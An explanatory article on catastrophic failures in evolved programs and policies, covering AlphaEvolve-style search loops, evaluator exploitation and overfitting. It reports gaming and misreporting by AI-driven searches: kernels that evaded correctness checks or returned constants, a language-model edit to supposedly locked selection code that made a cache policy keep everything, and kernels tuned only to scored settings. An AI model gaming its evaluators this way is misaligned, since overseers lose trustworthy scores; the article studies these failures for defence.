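# Preventing catastrophic failures in evolved programs and policies

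## How programs are evolved and what a catastrophic failure is

An evolved program is code produced by an automated search. The search generates many versions of a program, runs and scores each one, then edits the highest scorers to make the next versions. Researchers have evolved programs this way since the 1980s, at first with random edits. In current systems, a large language model writes the edits, and companies run the resulting code in data centres, warehouses and advertising systems.

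Evolutionary search keeps programs that score well, regardless of why they do. It can therefore select a program with a fault that deletes records or crashes a vehicle on an input that the scoring didn't cover. To use such programs safely, engineers have to know how the search arrives at them and decide which failures they cannot tolerate.

### The search loop

The model for most current systems is AlphaEvolve, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Its user supplies a starting program that works, however badly, and an evaluator, which is a script that runs a candidate program (one version of the code) and returns its score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reduce the rest to a loop of six steps:

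1. A controller, the ordinary code that runs the search, draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background the user has written.
3. A language model replies with a proposed edit.
4. The controller applies the edit to the parent, which yields a new candidate.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns one or more scores.
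6. The candidate goes into the database with its scores attached.

Then the loop starts again, with many copies running in parallel. Run lengths vary a lot. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes customers including the retailer Coolblue, which needed about 200 rounds to improve its sales forecasts, and the payments company Klarna, which went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

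The user puts a pair of comment lines around each block of code that the model may rewrite, and the rest of the program stays fixed. A block can start as a one-line function that returns a constant. Engineers therefore choose in advance which parts of a system can pick up new faults, although a bad value from an evolved block can still cause damage elsewhere.

The model writes each edit as a difference, which quotes an exact stretch of the current code and gives the text to replace it. This lets the model change three lines of a long file and leave the rest alone. Over 15 such edits, AlphaEvolve changed the optimiser, starting values and loss function (the quantity to be minimised) of a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices.

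Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on scoring a single candidate. To avoid wasting that computing on bad candidates, the user can arrange the tests in stages of rising difficulty. A new candidate first runs on a small scale, which weeds out plainly broken code, and it reaches each harder stage only after doing well enough on the earlier ones. The scores don't measure how a candidate handles inputs harder or stranger than those the user put in the last stage.

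Selection, the choice of which candidates to build on, is looser than keeping the single best one, because a search that only ever edits the top scorer tends to get stuck. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, give the exact rule for FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor. FunSearch splits its programs among separate populations called islands. Every four hours it wipes the worse half of the islands and restarts each from the best program of a surviving one. Within an island it groups the programs that have identical scores on every input, and it picks group *i* with probability

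$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where *s* is a group's overall score and *T* sets how strongly the search favours high scores: a small *T* puts nearly all the weight on the top group, a large one spreads it out. Apart from *T*, only the scores enter the formula. If the score leaves out some kind of harm, that harm has no influence on which group the search builds on.

### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

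This kind of search was originally called genetic programming. Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021), in *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, date the first paper to 1985. *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (1994) appeared in a statistics journal. New programs came from mutation, which replaces a random piece of a program, and crossover, which swaps pieces between two programs. The user usually described the task by listing inputs with their correct outputs. Sobania and colleagues found that by 2021 such methods had solved all but three of a standard set of 29 beginners' programming problems, but did worse where a solution needed loops or had to combine several sub-tasks. Someone also had to design the mutation rules for each new kind of problem.

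In 2009, Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to software that people already used. In *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, they evolved variants of existing programs to remove known bugs, without a formal description of what the programs should do. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the resulting repair tool, which uses the program's own test suite as its guide. Some tests reproduce the bug, and the others represent the behavior the program must keep. A repair can pass all of these tests and still break behavior they don't cover.

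FunSearch replaced random mutation with a language model. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, using about a million samples from the model. AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. Open-source counterparts, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, appeared within months. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) mentions these and tests AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some newer systems give the model more control over the search. In *AVO* (2026), a coding agent that plans, runs tools and revises its own work replaces the fixed editing step. Over seven days without human intervention, it tried more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation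 on a graphics chip.

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, and Google opened the system to all its cloud customers in July 2026. FM Logistic has used it to improve warehouse routing by 10.4%, and JetBrains has used it to speed up its programming tools. Within Google, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has changed the rules for merging stored files in the Spanner database and found better rules for what a cache should discard. By then, an evolved data-centre scheduler had been in service for about two years. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a search at Meta that can run in evolutionary or other modes and writes kernels for hundreds of models, which serve billions of users a day. Google's announcements report gains but no failure rates, so they don't show how often evolved code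 goes wrong in service.

*EvoMaestro* (2026) states two preconditions for the method. The solution must be an executable program, and a computer must be able to score it by running it safely and applying a "sufficiently reliable metric". The first is easy to check, but most problems with evolved programs start with the second.

### Evolved code, evolved policies and how to judge them

A sorting routine or a GPU kernel takes an input, returns an output and stops. A policy is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action, observes what has changed and chooses again. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) describes a policy evolved for a simulated Moon landing. It repeatedly reads eight numbers (position, speed, angle, whether the legs touch the ground) and picks one of four engine commands until the craft is down. The craft can survive a badly timed burn or crash after a series of individually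 sensible ones, so a test of a policy has to cover whole episodes.

Programs and policies overlap. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to evolve a rule for bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next appears. The evolved part is a short function that scores the bins, but it acts as a policy in that each choice changes which bins remain open for later items.

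A specification states what the program must do on every permitted input. For example, a sorting routine's specification could require the output to contain exactly the input's items, in ascending order. A counterexample is a permitted input on which the program violates its specification.

An oracle decides whether a particular output is right. For example, Meta's kernel search compares each evolved kernel's output with the result of the same calculation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and rejects the kernel if the two differ too much.

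The baseline program is the existing one that the evolved program would replace. For bin packing, the baseline was best fit, an old rule that puts each item in the bin where it leaves the least room. On one standard test set, best fit used 5.81% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 5.30% more. In KernelEvolve, PyTorch code is both the baseline and the oracle. A kernel's score is the baseline's running time divided by the kernel's, or zero if the output is wrong.

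A held-out test consists of cases whose contents and results the search never sees. When Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for how Google's chips should divide large matrix multiplications, they collected real input sizes from users, gave half to the search, and held out the other half to test whether the rule also worked on those.

### What makes a failure catastrophic

A failure is catastrophic when it is both severe and irreversible. It is severe if the loss is much larger than what the program gains in ordinary operation, and irreversible if no retry, rollback or repair can undo the loss. A kernel that runs slowly on odd input sizes is neither. A scheduler that takes a large website down for a day is severe, but engineers can bring the site back by restoring the old scheduler. A clean-up routine that deletes the only copy of a hospital's records is both. Severity and irreversibility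 are matters of degree, and they depend on the surroundings at least as much as on the code. If the hospital had a backup from the night before, the same clean-up routine would be only a nuisance.

A program that can fail catastrophically may well have the highest average score of any candidate. Programs with low averages are easy to deal with because the search drops them.

*Code Evolution for Control*, for example, scores a Moon lander policy by its mean reward over ten episodes. An episode succeeds if it earns at least 200 points, and a crash subtracts 100. For two imaginary policies, we can assume that an episode ending in a crash totals −100.

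| | Nine episodes | Tenth episode | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 210 each | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Policy B | 260 each | −100 | 224 | −100 |

Policy B wins because it flies a little more efficiently, even though it destroys the spacecraft one time in ten. Its mean is also above the threshold for success. A heavier crash penalty would help, but the rarer the crash, the heavier the penalty must be. With one crash in ten, the crashed episode would have to total less than −240 before A scored higher on average. With one crash in a thousand, it would have to total less than −49,740. At the lower rate, ten episodes contain no crash about 99% of the time, so the penalty would usually have no effect.

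Part of the problem is that evaluators combine many results into one number, and designers of these searches have ways around that. KernelEvolve gives a wrong output a score of zero, however fast the program is. Coolblue's evaluator puts a strict penalty on forecasting too little demand, which leaves shelves empty. Sobania and colleagues describe lexicase selection, which uses test cases one at a time in random order instead of averaging the results. It keeps only the candidates with the lowest error on the first case, compares those on the next, and continues until one is left or the cases run out. A candidate that fails badly on one case is eliminated whenever that case comes up early and a rival handles it better. None of these methods addresses a failure that the evaluator's test cases don't trigger.

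### Two ways to reduce the damage

If a program runs *N* times a year, fails catastrophically with probability *p* on each run, and each such failure costs *c*, the expected damage per year is

$$N \times p \times c$$

Suppose the clean-up routine runs a million times a year and destroys records once in ten million runs, at a cost of $5 million each time. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. Engineers can cut that to $50,000 by making the failure ten times rarer, or by keeping backups that reduce the cost of each failure to a tenth.

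These are equal in theory but require very different evidence in practice. To claim the rarer failure, engineers must show that the routine goes wrong no more than once in a hundred million runs, through better scoring, held-out tests, a deliberate search for counterexamples, or a proof. The backup works even if nobody knows where the fault is, provided that it exists before the failure and the routine cannot delete it. A fallback also limits the damage, by having a simpler trusted program take over when the evolved one fails a check. So does a staged release, in which new code gets a small share of the real work first and more only if nothing goes wrong. A fault that appears while the code handles 1% of the work can damage at most that 1%.

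The product also understates the case for lowering *c*, because it gives one loss of $5 million the same weight as fifty losses of $100,000. The single loss is worse for an organisation that it would bankrupt.

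## Evolved programs that exploit errors in their scoring

If a flaw in the evaluator gives a high score to a program that hasn't done the task, the search keeps that program and builds on it. This is evaluator exploitation, which many researchers call reward hacking. It differs from overfitting, where a program does the task well on the scored cases but worse on others. In evaluator exploitation, the score is wrong even for the cases the evaluator ran.

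### Early cases

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches with surprising results. They suspect the most common surprise is a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. The accounts show how this happens, but a collection of anecdotes can't establish how often it does.

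In 1994, Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures made of blocks, hoping that they would learn to walk. The score was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some somersaulting to keep their speed up. The score counted speed from falling as well as walking, so Sims had to let each creature settle before the measurement began.

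Changing the measure doesn't always help. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were motionless towers. He then scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures evolved a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They didn't jump, but toppled head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air and beat the earlier jumps nearly tenfold.

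The repair tool GenProg scores a candidate program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list counts as sorted. The tests did not check sorting's other requirement, that the output must contain the input's items.

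In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The test function gave full marks when it found no file, so every candidate in the population then received a perfect score. A third evaluator limited processor time but not elapsed time, and the search found programs that slept forever.

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored it partly on how little stress it put on the aircraft, cable and pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They commanded forces so large that the number overflowed and wrapped round to zero, which the simulator treated as a perfectly gentle stop. On a real carrier, the same commands could have killed the crew. The simulator did not check that forces stayed within the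 range it could represent.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolved GPU kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's framework for programming its chips. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran it on KernelBench, a set of 250 machine-learning operations written in PyTorch. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, then measured its speedup. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

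Outsiders who tried the kernels couldn't reproduce the gains. A Twitter user called main_horse helped to identify the reason, a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The amended paper says this happened in "a small percentage of cases", but in a public statement quoted by Halfacree, Sakana referred to "a number of cases" and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised a revision. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that the true gain looked closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* (2025). Sakana scaled back its headline claim but did not fully retract it, since the amended paper still reports speedups of at least 50 times for some operations.

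Sakana had run into a related problem before the announcement. Halfacree reports that it discarded some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. This can easily happen because newly allocated GPU memory may still hold data from its previous use. If the evaluator has just computed the correct answer and released the memory, a kernel that writes nothing can return that answer very quickly. To prevent this, the evaluator has to ensure that the kernel cannot access a correct answer.

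Six days before the date on Sakana's paper, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had also given a public warning, describing several kinds of KernelBench task it had removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, dropped tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can hide a real mistake. It also dropped tasks whose outputs barely changed with the input, because a program could store one answer and return it every time. Lange, Prasad and colleagues mention this filtering but explain that they kept the tasks unchanged and relied on sanity checks of their best kernels.

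In a follow-up from Sakana, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an improved version of the search on 200 of the tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when the flawed tasks were excluded. They found false speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduced a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench.

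In both printed examples, the kernel's answer is correct. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch baseline used an inefficient method, while the evolved kernel multiplied each row by one number and ran 51 times faster. Most of that speedup comes from the baseline's inefficiency, and a programmer could have gotten much of it by rewriting the PyTorch code.

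The other kernel ran 124 times faster. Its task was to perform a large three-dimensional convolution, average the result down to one value per position and apply softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the correct output is the same for every input. The kernel returned that constant. Its code still contained the convolution, but nothing used the result, so a compiler could remove it. Comparing outputs can't expose this because the outputs match, so the benchmark needed a check that the answer depended on the input.

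The corrected average is approximate. Lange, Sun and colleagues used four numerical tests to find flawed tasks, but most of the exclusions came from asking a language model which baselines were inefficient. A physical limit is a more reliable check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, works out the shortest time a chip could take to do a calculation, and treats any faster kernel as a sign that "something is wrong".

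### A cache policy that kept everything

A language model caches intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its prompt. With long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' entries to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved such policies with OpenEvolve, the open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. It scored each policy by how well a model with the reduced cache answered questions from RULER, a benchmark that tests finding information in long texts.

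Two of four runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache, and the best hand-designed policies scored only about 70. This made the researchers suspicious, so they checked which tokens the evolved policies kept and found that they kept all of them.

The fault was in one line of code, which was originally `np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`, where *k* is the number of tokens the policy may keep. The call to `np.argpartition` reorders the positions of all the tokens so that the *k* with the highest scores come last, and `[-k:]` selects those *k*. The language model had dropped the `[-k:]` in an edit, so the function returned every position. The surrounding code did not check that the policy kept to its budget, and the evaluator measured the quality of the answers without counting the tokens.

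A server relying on this policy would have needed about eight times its planned memory. Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters in both programs, which had received the same false score, and tested them again. One scored 68.2, close to the hand-designed policies, and the other scored 27.0, far below them.

For later runs, the researchers moved the selection function outside the comment lines that mark which code the search may edit. One run of 1,500 rounds produced a genuine policy at round 1,073 that scored about 90.7 at a slightly milder setting, within half a point of the best policy in the project. At round 1,264, a new policy took the lead with a score of 95.6. Its selection function was missing the same five characters, although that code was now supposed to be locked.

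OpenEvolve didn't enforce the lock. Its default prompt included no warning that any code was off limits, although the rule was in a comment in the file. The part of the system that applied edits also accepted changes outside the markers. Earlier in the same run, another edit had cut a locked data structure from 22 fields to 5. The good policy from round 1,073 came from a line of programs whose locked code had stayed intact by chance.

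### The load balancer that dropped its experts

Some large language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to make and which GPU gets each copy. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved load balancers as one of ten case studies in computer systems research. Half of the score came from how evenly the balancer spread the work over the GPUs and half from how fast it ran.

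One candidate achieved a very even load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The evaluator measured balance only among the experts the program had placed, and didn't require it to place all of them. In a working model, tokens that needed a missing expert could not have been processed. The researchers then required at least one copy of each expert.

Their other searches went wrong in similar ways. A program for sending data between clouds appeared to cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. A program for assigning models to GPUs deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error, and carried on without a limit.

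Earlier in the same paper, Cheng and colleagues argue that systems research suits this kind of search because correctness is easy to check. Their examples include whether a load balancer schedules every task and whether a router forwards every packet. Such checks are easy, but someone has to think of them, and the evaluators first ran without very similar ones.

They also found that exploits were more frequent and subtler when the model could rewrite whole files. They recommend small edits because code outside the marked block would then be safe. The cache study undermines part of this advice, because a small edit of this kind changed its selection function. Whether small edits protect the rest of the code therefore depends on whether the software rejects edits outside the block.

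### Four causes

These cases come down to four causes, each of which calls for a different check.

| Cause | Cases | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked output property | Empty list, full cache, absent experts, unsent data | Is the output complete and within its limits? |
| Shared memory or files | Deleted answer files, reused PyTorch results | Can the candidate read or change the correct answers? |
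| Poor proxy | Falling creatures, sleeping programs, slow baseline, constant output | Could the score rise without any progress on the task? |
| Editable scoring code | Rewritten selection function, deleted memory limit | Is the code that the score relies on still the original? |

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what the user wants. Feldt's brakes also belong in that row, because the simulator's force stood in for the real force and stopped tracking it when its value overflowed. Sakana's memory exploit seems to belong with the shared memory cases, though its description is brief.

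The second cache failure required both an unlocked function and an evaluator that didn't count tokens, so fixing either would have prevented it. But the first failure involved an edit to code that the search was allowed to change, so counting tokens was the only fix that would have prevented both failures. This is a reason to check outputs first and treat locked code as a second barrier.

Poor proxies are the hardest scoring errors to fix. An engineer can specify in advance that a sorted list must keep its items or that a policy must stay within its budget, but listing every way of moving fast that isn't walking is much harder. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results violated a different physical law, and they gave up on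 the collaboration.

### Why selection finds these flaws

Programs can evolve to exploit scoring errors without any program or language model intending it. GenProg made random edits and had no representation of its tests. The search discards most random edits that break a program, because they lower its score, but keeps the few that raise it.

Long runs make such accidents likely. If each edit has probability *q* of opening a flaw in the evaluator, the probability of at least one such edit in *n* attempts is

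$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If each edit has a one-in-a-thousand chance (*q*) of finding the flaw, a run of 1,500 edits has a 78% chance of finding it, and a run of 6,000 has a 99.8% chance. These figures assume that edits are independent, which they aren't really, but a run still has to find the flaw only once, because selection then keeps the programs that exploit it.

Exploits are also often simpler than solutions. Lehman and colleagues note that for evolved creatures, falling over is simpler than walking. In the cache study, deleting five characters was enough to outscore the best genuine policy from the long run. No genuine policy could reach the false score, because a policy that discards most of the cache will usually lose some information, while one that keeps everything loses none.

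Selection can work around a check designed to stop it, because the programs that the check misses survive and reproduce. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent small self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Programs now survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of being measured as slow during the test.

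A language model could also target the evaluator on purpose, since it was trained on text about tests and benchmarks. It is unclear from the published cases whether that happened, and the missing `[-k:]` could just as well be a mistake. Poudel and colleagues used a fairly small model without step-by-step reasoning, and they expect stronger models to respect an unenforced lock more often. They may be right, but a mistake that raises the score survives selection just as well as a deliberate exploit.

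The known cases are probably skewed toward large exploits. A perfect landing, a hundredfold speedup and a compressed cache that matched an uncompressed one were all hard to believe, so people investigated them. An exploit that raised a score by 3% would look like ordinary progress.

### How one false score spreads

A program with a falsely high score becomes a parent more often than its rivals. Suppose an island in FunSearch has nine groups of programs that each have a correct score of 70, and one group with a false score of 95.6. FunSearch's selection rule picks a parent from the group with the false score 59% of the time when *T* is 10, and 95% of the time when *T* is 5. That parent's descendants inherit the exploit unless an edit happens to repair it, and a repair lowers the score. Separate islands offer only temporary protection, because FunSearch restarts its weaker islands from the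 best programs of the stronger ones.

The exploit also spreads through prompts. The AI CUDA Engineer showed its language models up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, so that the models could infer what made kernels fast. A kernel that evaded the check would have appeared among the best examples. The system also archived successful kernels and reused them as examples for related tasks. Unlike an optimisation for convolutions, which may be useless for sorting, a trick that defeats a shared evaluator can work on every task. Lange, Prasad and colleagues released more than 17,000 kernels labelled as correct and suggested training new models on them, which could carry an exploit beyond the original search.

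Once a cache policy keeps every token, its formula for ranking them has no effect on the score. The search then stops improving the formula, which is the part of the program that matters, and no longer rejects edits that ruin it. This may be why one of the two false winners scored only 27.0 after its repair.

A search can lose good programs when a false winner overtakes them. In the long cache run, the search didn't keep the genuine policy from round 1,073, and Poudel and colleagues had to go back and report it as the run's real result. Fixing the evaluator partway through wouldn't have been enough, because the database stores each program with the score it received at the time. Until someone rescores the old programs, the false winner stays at the top and the search keeps using it as a parent.

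## Evolved programs that work only on the cases they were scored on

A search can still select a bad program after the evaluator is fixed, because the program can overfit the cases it was scored on. Overfitting is harder to spot than evaluator exploitation because every score in the search's records is accurate.

### How much room tests leave

A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, and many different programs give the right output on all of them. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random edits to 22 programs and reran their tests. Each edit copied, deleted or swapped a statement or machine instruction in code that at least one test executed. On average, 36.8% of the edited programs still passed every test. The researchers call this share the program's mutational robustness.

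Weak tests are part of the reason edited programs still pass. Among everyday software such as web servers and compression tools, whose tests executed well under half of the code, 43.7% of the edited versions passed. But 26.7% also passed for four small sorting programs whose tests executed every instruction. When the test for bubble sort ignored the output and checked only that the program compiled and didn't crash, 84.8% passed.

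Some edits that pass the tests leave the program correct. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 passing variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all were valid sorting programs. Most printed different spacing or changed internal values that never reached the output. Such variants can also be useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants that passed the existing tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant also passed a withheld test that exposed the bug.

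So programs with identical test results did behave differently outside the tests, in this case for the better. But selection can't favour the better ones, because a variant that removes a bug the tests miss gets the same score as one that adds such a bug. The differences can also accumulate. Starting from an insertion sort of fewer than 200 machine instructions, the researchers made 250 edits in a row, and every version they kept passed its tests.

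### Repairs that removed features

Evolved programs can fail even on the cases they were scored on. GenProg is an evolutionary repair tool whose developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran all 414 reported repairs and found that 304 gave wrong output on at least one of the inputs used to accept them. The evaluator had accepted them because its test scripts were faulty. Most scripts for the image library libtiff checked only that the program exited without an error code. The script for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP and ran on the version under repair, so a crash could count as a pass.

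The other 110 repairs did pass their tests, but only 5 were correct, and those 5 covered just 2 of the 105 defects. Of the 110, 104 amounted to a single deletion, or to a return or exit command that skipped the code after it. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made that test pass without affecting the others.

Some of these deletions were dangerous. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow was rejecting valid input. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Another repair left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

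Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much evolutionary search contributed to GenProg's results. Kali found test-passing repairs for 27 defects and correct repairs for 3, while GenProg found test-passing repairs for 18 and correct repairs for 2.

They also wrote a new test to expose each wrong repair and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new repairs for two defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests to expose those too, it produced no repairs. This is safer, since no repair is better than one that opens a security hole. But better tests can't help a search find a correct program that its edits can't reach. A later repair tool could reach correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could reach only 3 of those.

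Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Claire Le Goues, who had helped develop GenProg, measured the damage outside the tests more directly in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from students' homework. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a model solution. They repaired the programs using one suite and tested the results on the other.

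The repairs were unlikely to raise the share of held-out tests that a program passed. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break further tests as to fix them. This matters for evolved code in general, because the programs that companies want to improve usually work well already. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better repairs, and so did tests that a person had written from the requirements. The students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact results may not apply to large software, but GenProg's record on real programs is consistent with them.

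### Repairs by language models

Language models now write most experimental program repairs. Many of the tools that use them don't evolve a population, but they still accept a patch when it passes the tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) lists several recent systems that overfit to the tests, including Google's Passerine.

*BRIEF* (2026) tested a repair agent on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, and compared every test-passing patch with the developers' own fix. With the model GPT-6-Luna, 59 of 74 such patches were correct, and with DeepSeek-V3.2, 66 of 77 were. So 14% to 20% of the test-passing patches were wrong, compared with 95% for GenProg. The comparison is rough because the bugs differ and because the models may have seen some of the fixes in training, since Defects4J is public.

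A better tool can still produce more wrong patches in total. BRIEF's own method, which gives the agent a repair plan before it writes any code, raised the number of correct patches from GPT-6-Luna to 256 out of 336. The share of wrong patches rose only from 20% to 24%, but their number rose from 15 to 80, and someone has to find those 80 among patches that all pass.

Results are worse where the check is weaker. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025), a patch to the core of an operating system counted as successful if it stopped a crash. Of the 31 successful patches by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, that the researchers examined, 10 were equivalent to the developers' fixes, 7 changed the right functions without fixing the cause, and 14 did little more than stop the crash. Some wrong patches are narrow rules that handle only the failing test. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes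 this pattern and attributes 16% of the repair faults it observed to overfitting.

### GPU kernels tuned to their scored settings

When the score measures speed, a search can raise a program's score by making it fast on the scored cases without making it work well on the rest. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, August 2026) is the most detailed study of this. It uses 22 tasks in Metal, Apple's language for programming its graphics chips, of which ten are scientific calculations and twelve are cryptographic ones.

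Each task came with a working but unoptimised kernel, three scored settings and one held-out setting. A setting might be a grid size, a parameter such as the modulus (the number that the arithmetic wraps round at), or the way the input data are distributed. The score was

$$S = (f_1 f_2 f_3)^{1/3}$$

where each *f* is the kernel's speed in one setting as a fraction of the fastest the chip could go. A wrong output in any setting made the score zero.

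The search kept one program at a time and replaced it only when the language model wrote a version that scored higher. Most runs lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Gallego used Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and didn't ask any of them to exploit the benchmark.

The 65 runs produced 53 programs that beat the original by at least 5% on the scored settings. Of these, 37 (70%) also did so on the held-out setting. Some gains carried over in full. For example, Opus made a chain of hash calculations 17.3 times faster on the scored settings and 17.5 times faster on the held-out one.

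The other 16 wins (30%) didn't carry over. Two were harmless, because the original kernel was already close to the chip's limit in the held-out setting. Of the remaining 14, ten were slower than the original, two showed almost no gain and two gave wrong output. Most of the slowdowns were between 3% and 12%, but one program ran at about a third of the original speed and another at about a quarter. So about 4 of the 53 wins would have caused serious trouble in service. The two with wrong output are the most worrying, because wrong output is harder to notice than a slowdown.

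### Four ways the gains failed to carry over

Gallego sorted the failures by their cause in the code. The leaked settings in this table are among the 37 wins that passed the held-out test.

| Failure mode | Wins | Example | Scored speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to a scored setting | 9 | Proof step, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Error in code that never ran | 2 | Table lookup, Gemini | 36.5 | Wrong output |
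| Leaked held-out setting | 4 | Hash function, Gemini | 10.4 | 15.7 |
| Method fitted to the scored data | 3 | Filling buckets, Gemini | 6.87 | 1.02 |

The proof step multiplies entries from *d* tables of numbers. In every scored setting *d* was 2, and in the held-out one it was 3. The winning kernel had this shape:

```
if (d == 2u) {
    // three multiplications, written out in full
} else {
    // a general loop for every other value
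}
```

The search improved the upper branch, but the lower branch never ran during scoring, so there was no selection for improvements to it. The kernel's 8.14-fold gain on the upper branch became a 10% loss on the lower one. The task description had forbidden fixing values such as *d* at compile time, and the kernel met this requirement because it read *d* at run time before choosing a branch.

GPT-5.5 did something similar with a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing. Its kernel used fast code for the scored grid sizes and a slow general method for all others. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026), an earlier paper on the ten scientific tasks, reports that the speedup fell from 2.95x to 0.23x on a larger grid.

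A program can be tuned to its scored settings without a visible branch for them. In a task that multiplies long binary numbers, Opus rewrote a shared routine so that each thread kept a 16-entry table of partial results. In the scored settings, the compiler put three copies of the routine into each thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times faster. The held-out setting needed 15 copies, whose data no longer fitted in the chip's fastest memory, and the speed dropped to 0.34 times the original. The output was still correct, and the same code ran in the scored and held-out settings, so a reviewer looking for suspicious conditions would have found none.

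In the table lookup, all the scored settings did arithmetic modulo one prime, and the held-out setting used another. Gemini wrote code for both. To avoid slow division, its code for the second prime multiplied by a precomputed constant, but the value it used was off by five from the correct one, `0x22222221D` (about 9.2 billion). No scored case ran that line, so the search kept the kernel for its speed on the first prime. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task, and its kernel was 27.2 times faster than the original in the held-out setting.

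The other wrong output came from a program by Opus that draws random samples in a chosen number of dimensions. It had separate versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and used the 32-dimensional version for any other number, so it returned wrong samples in the held-out setting, which had 24 dimensions.

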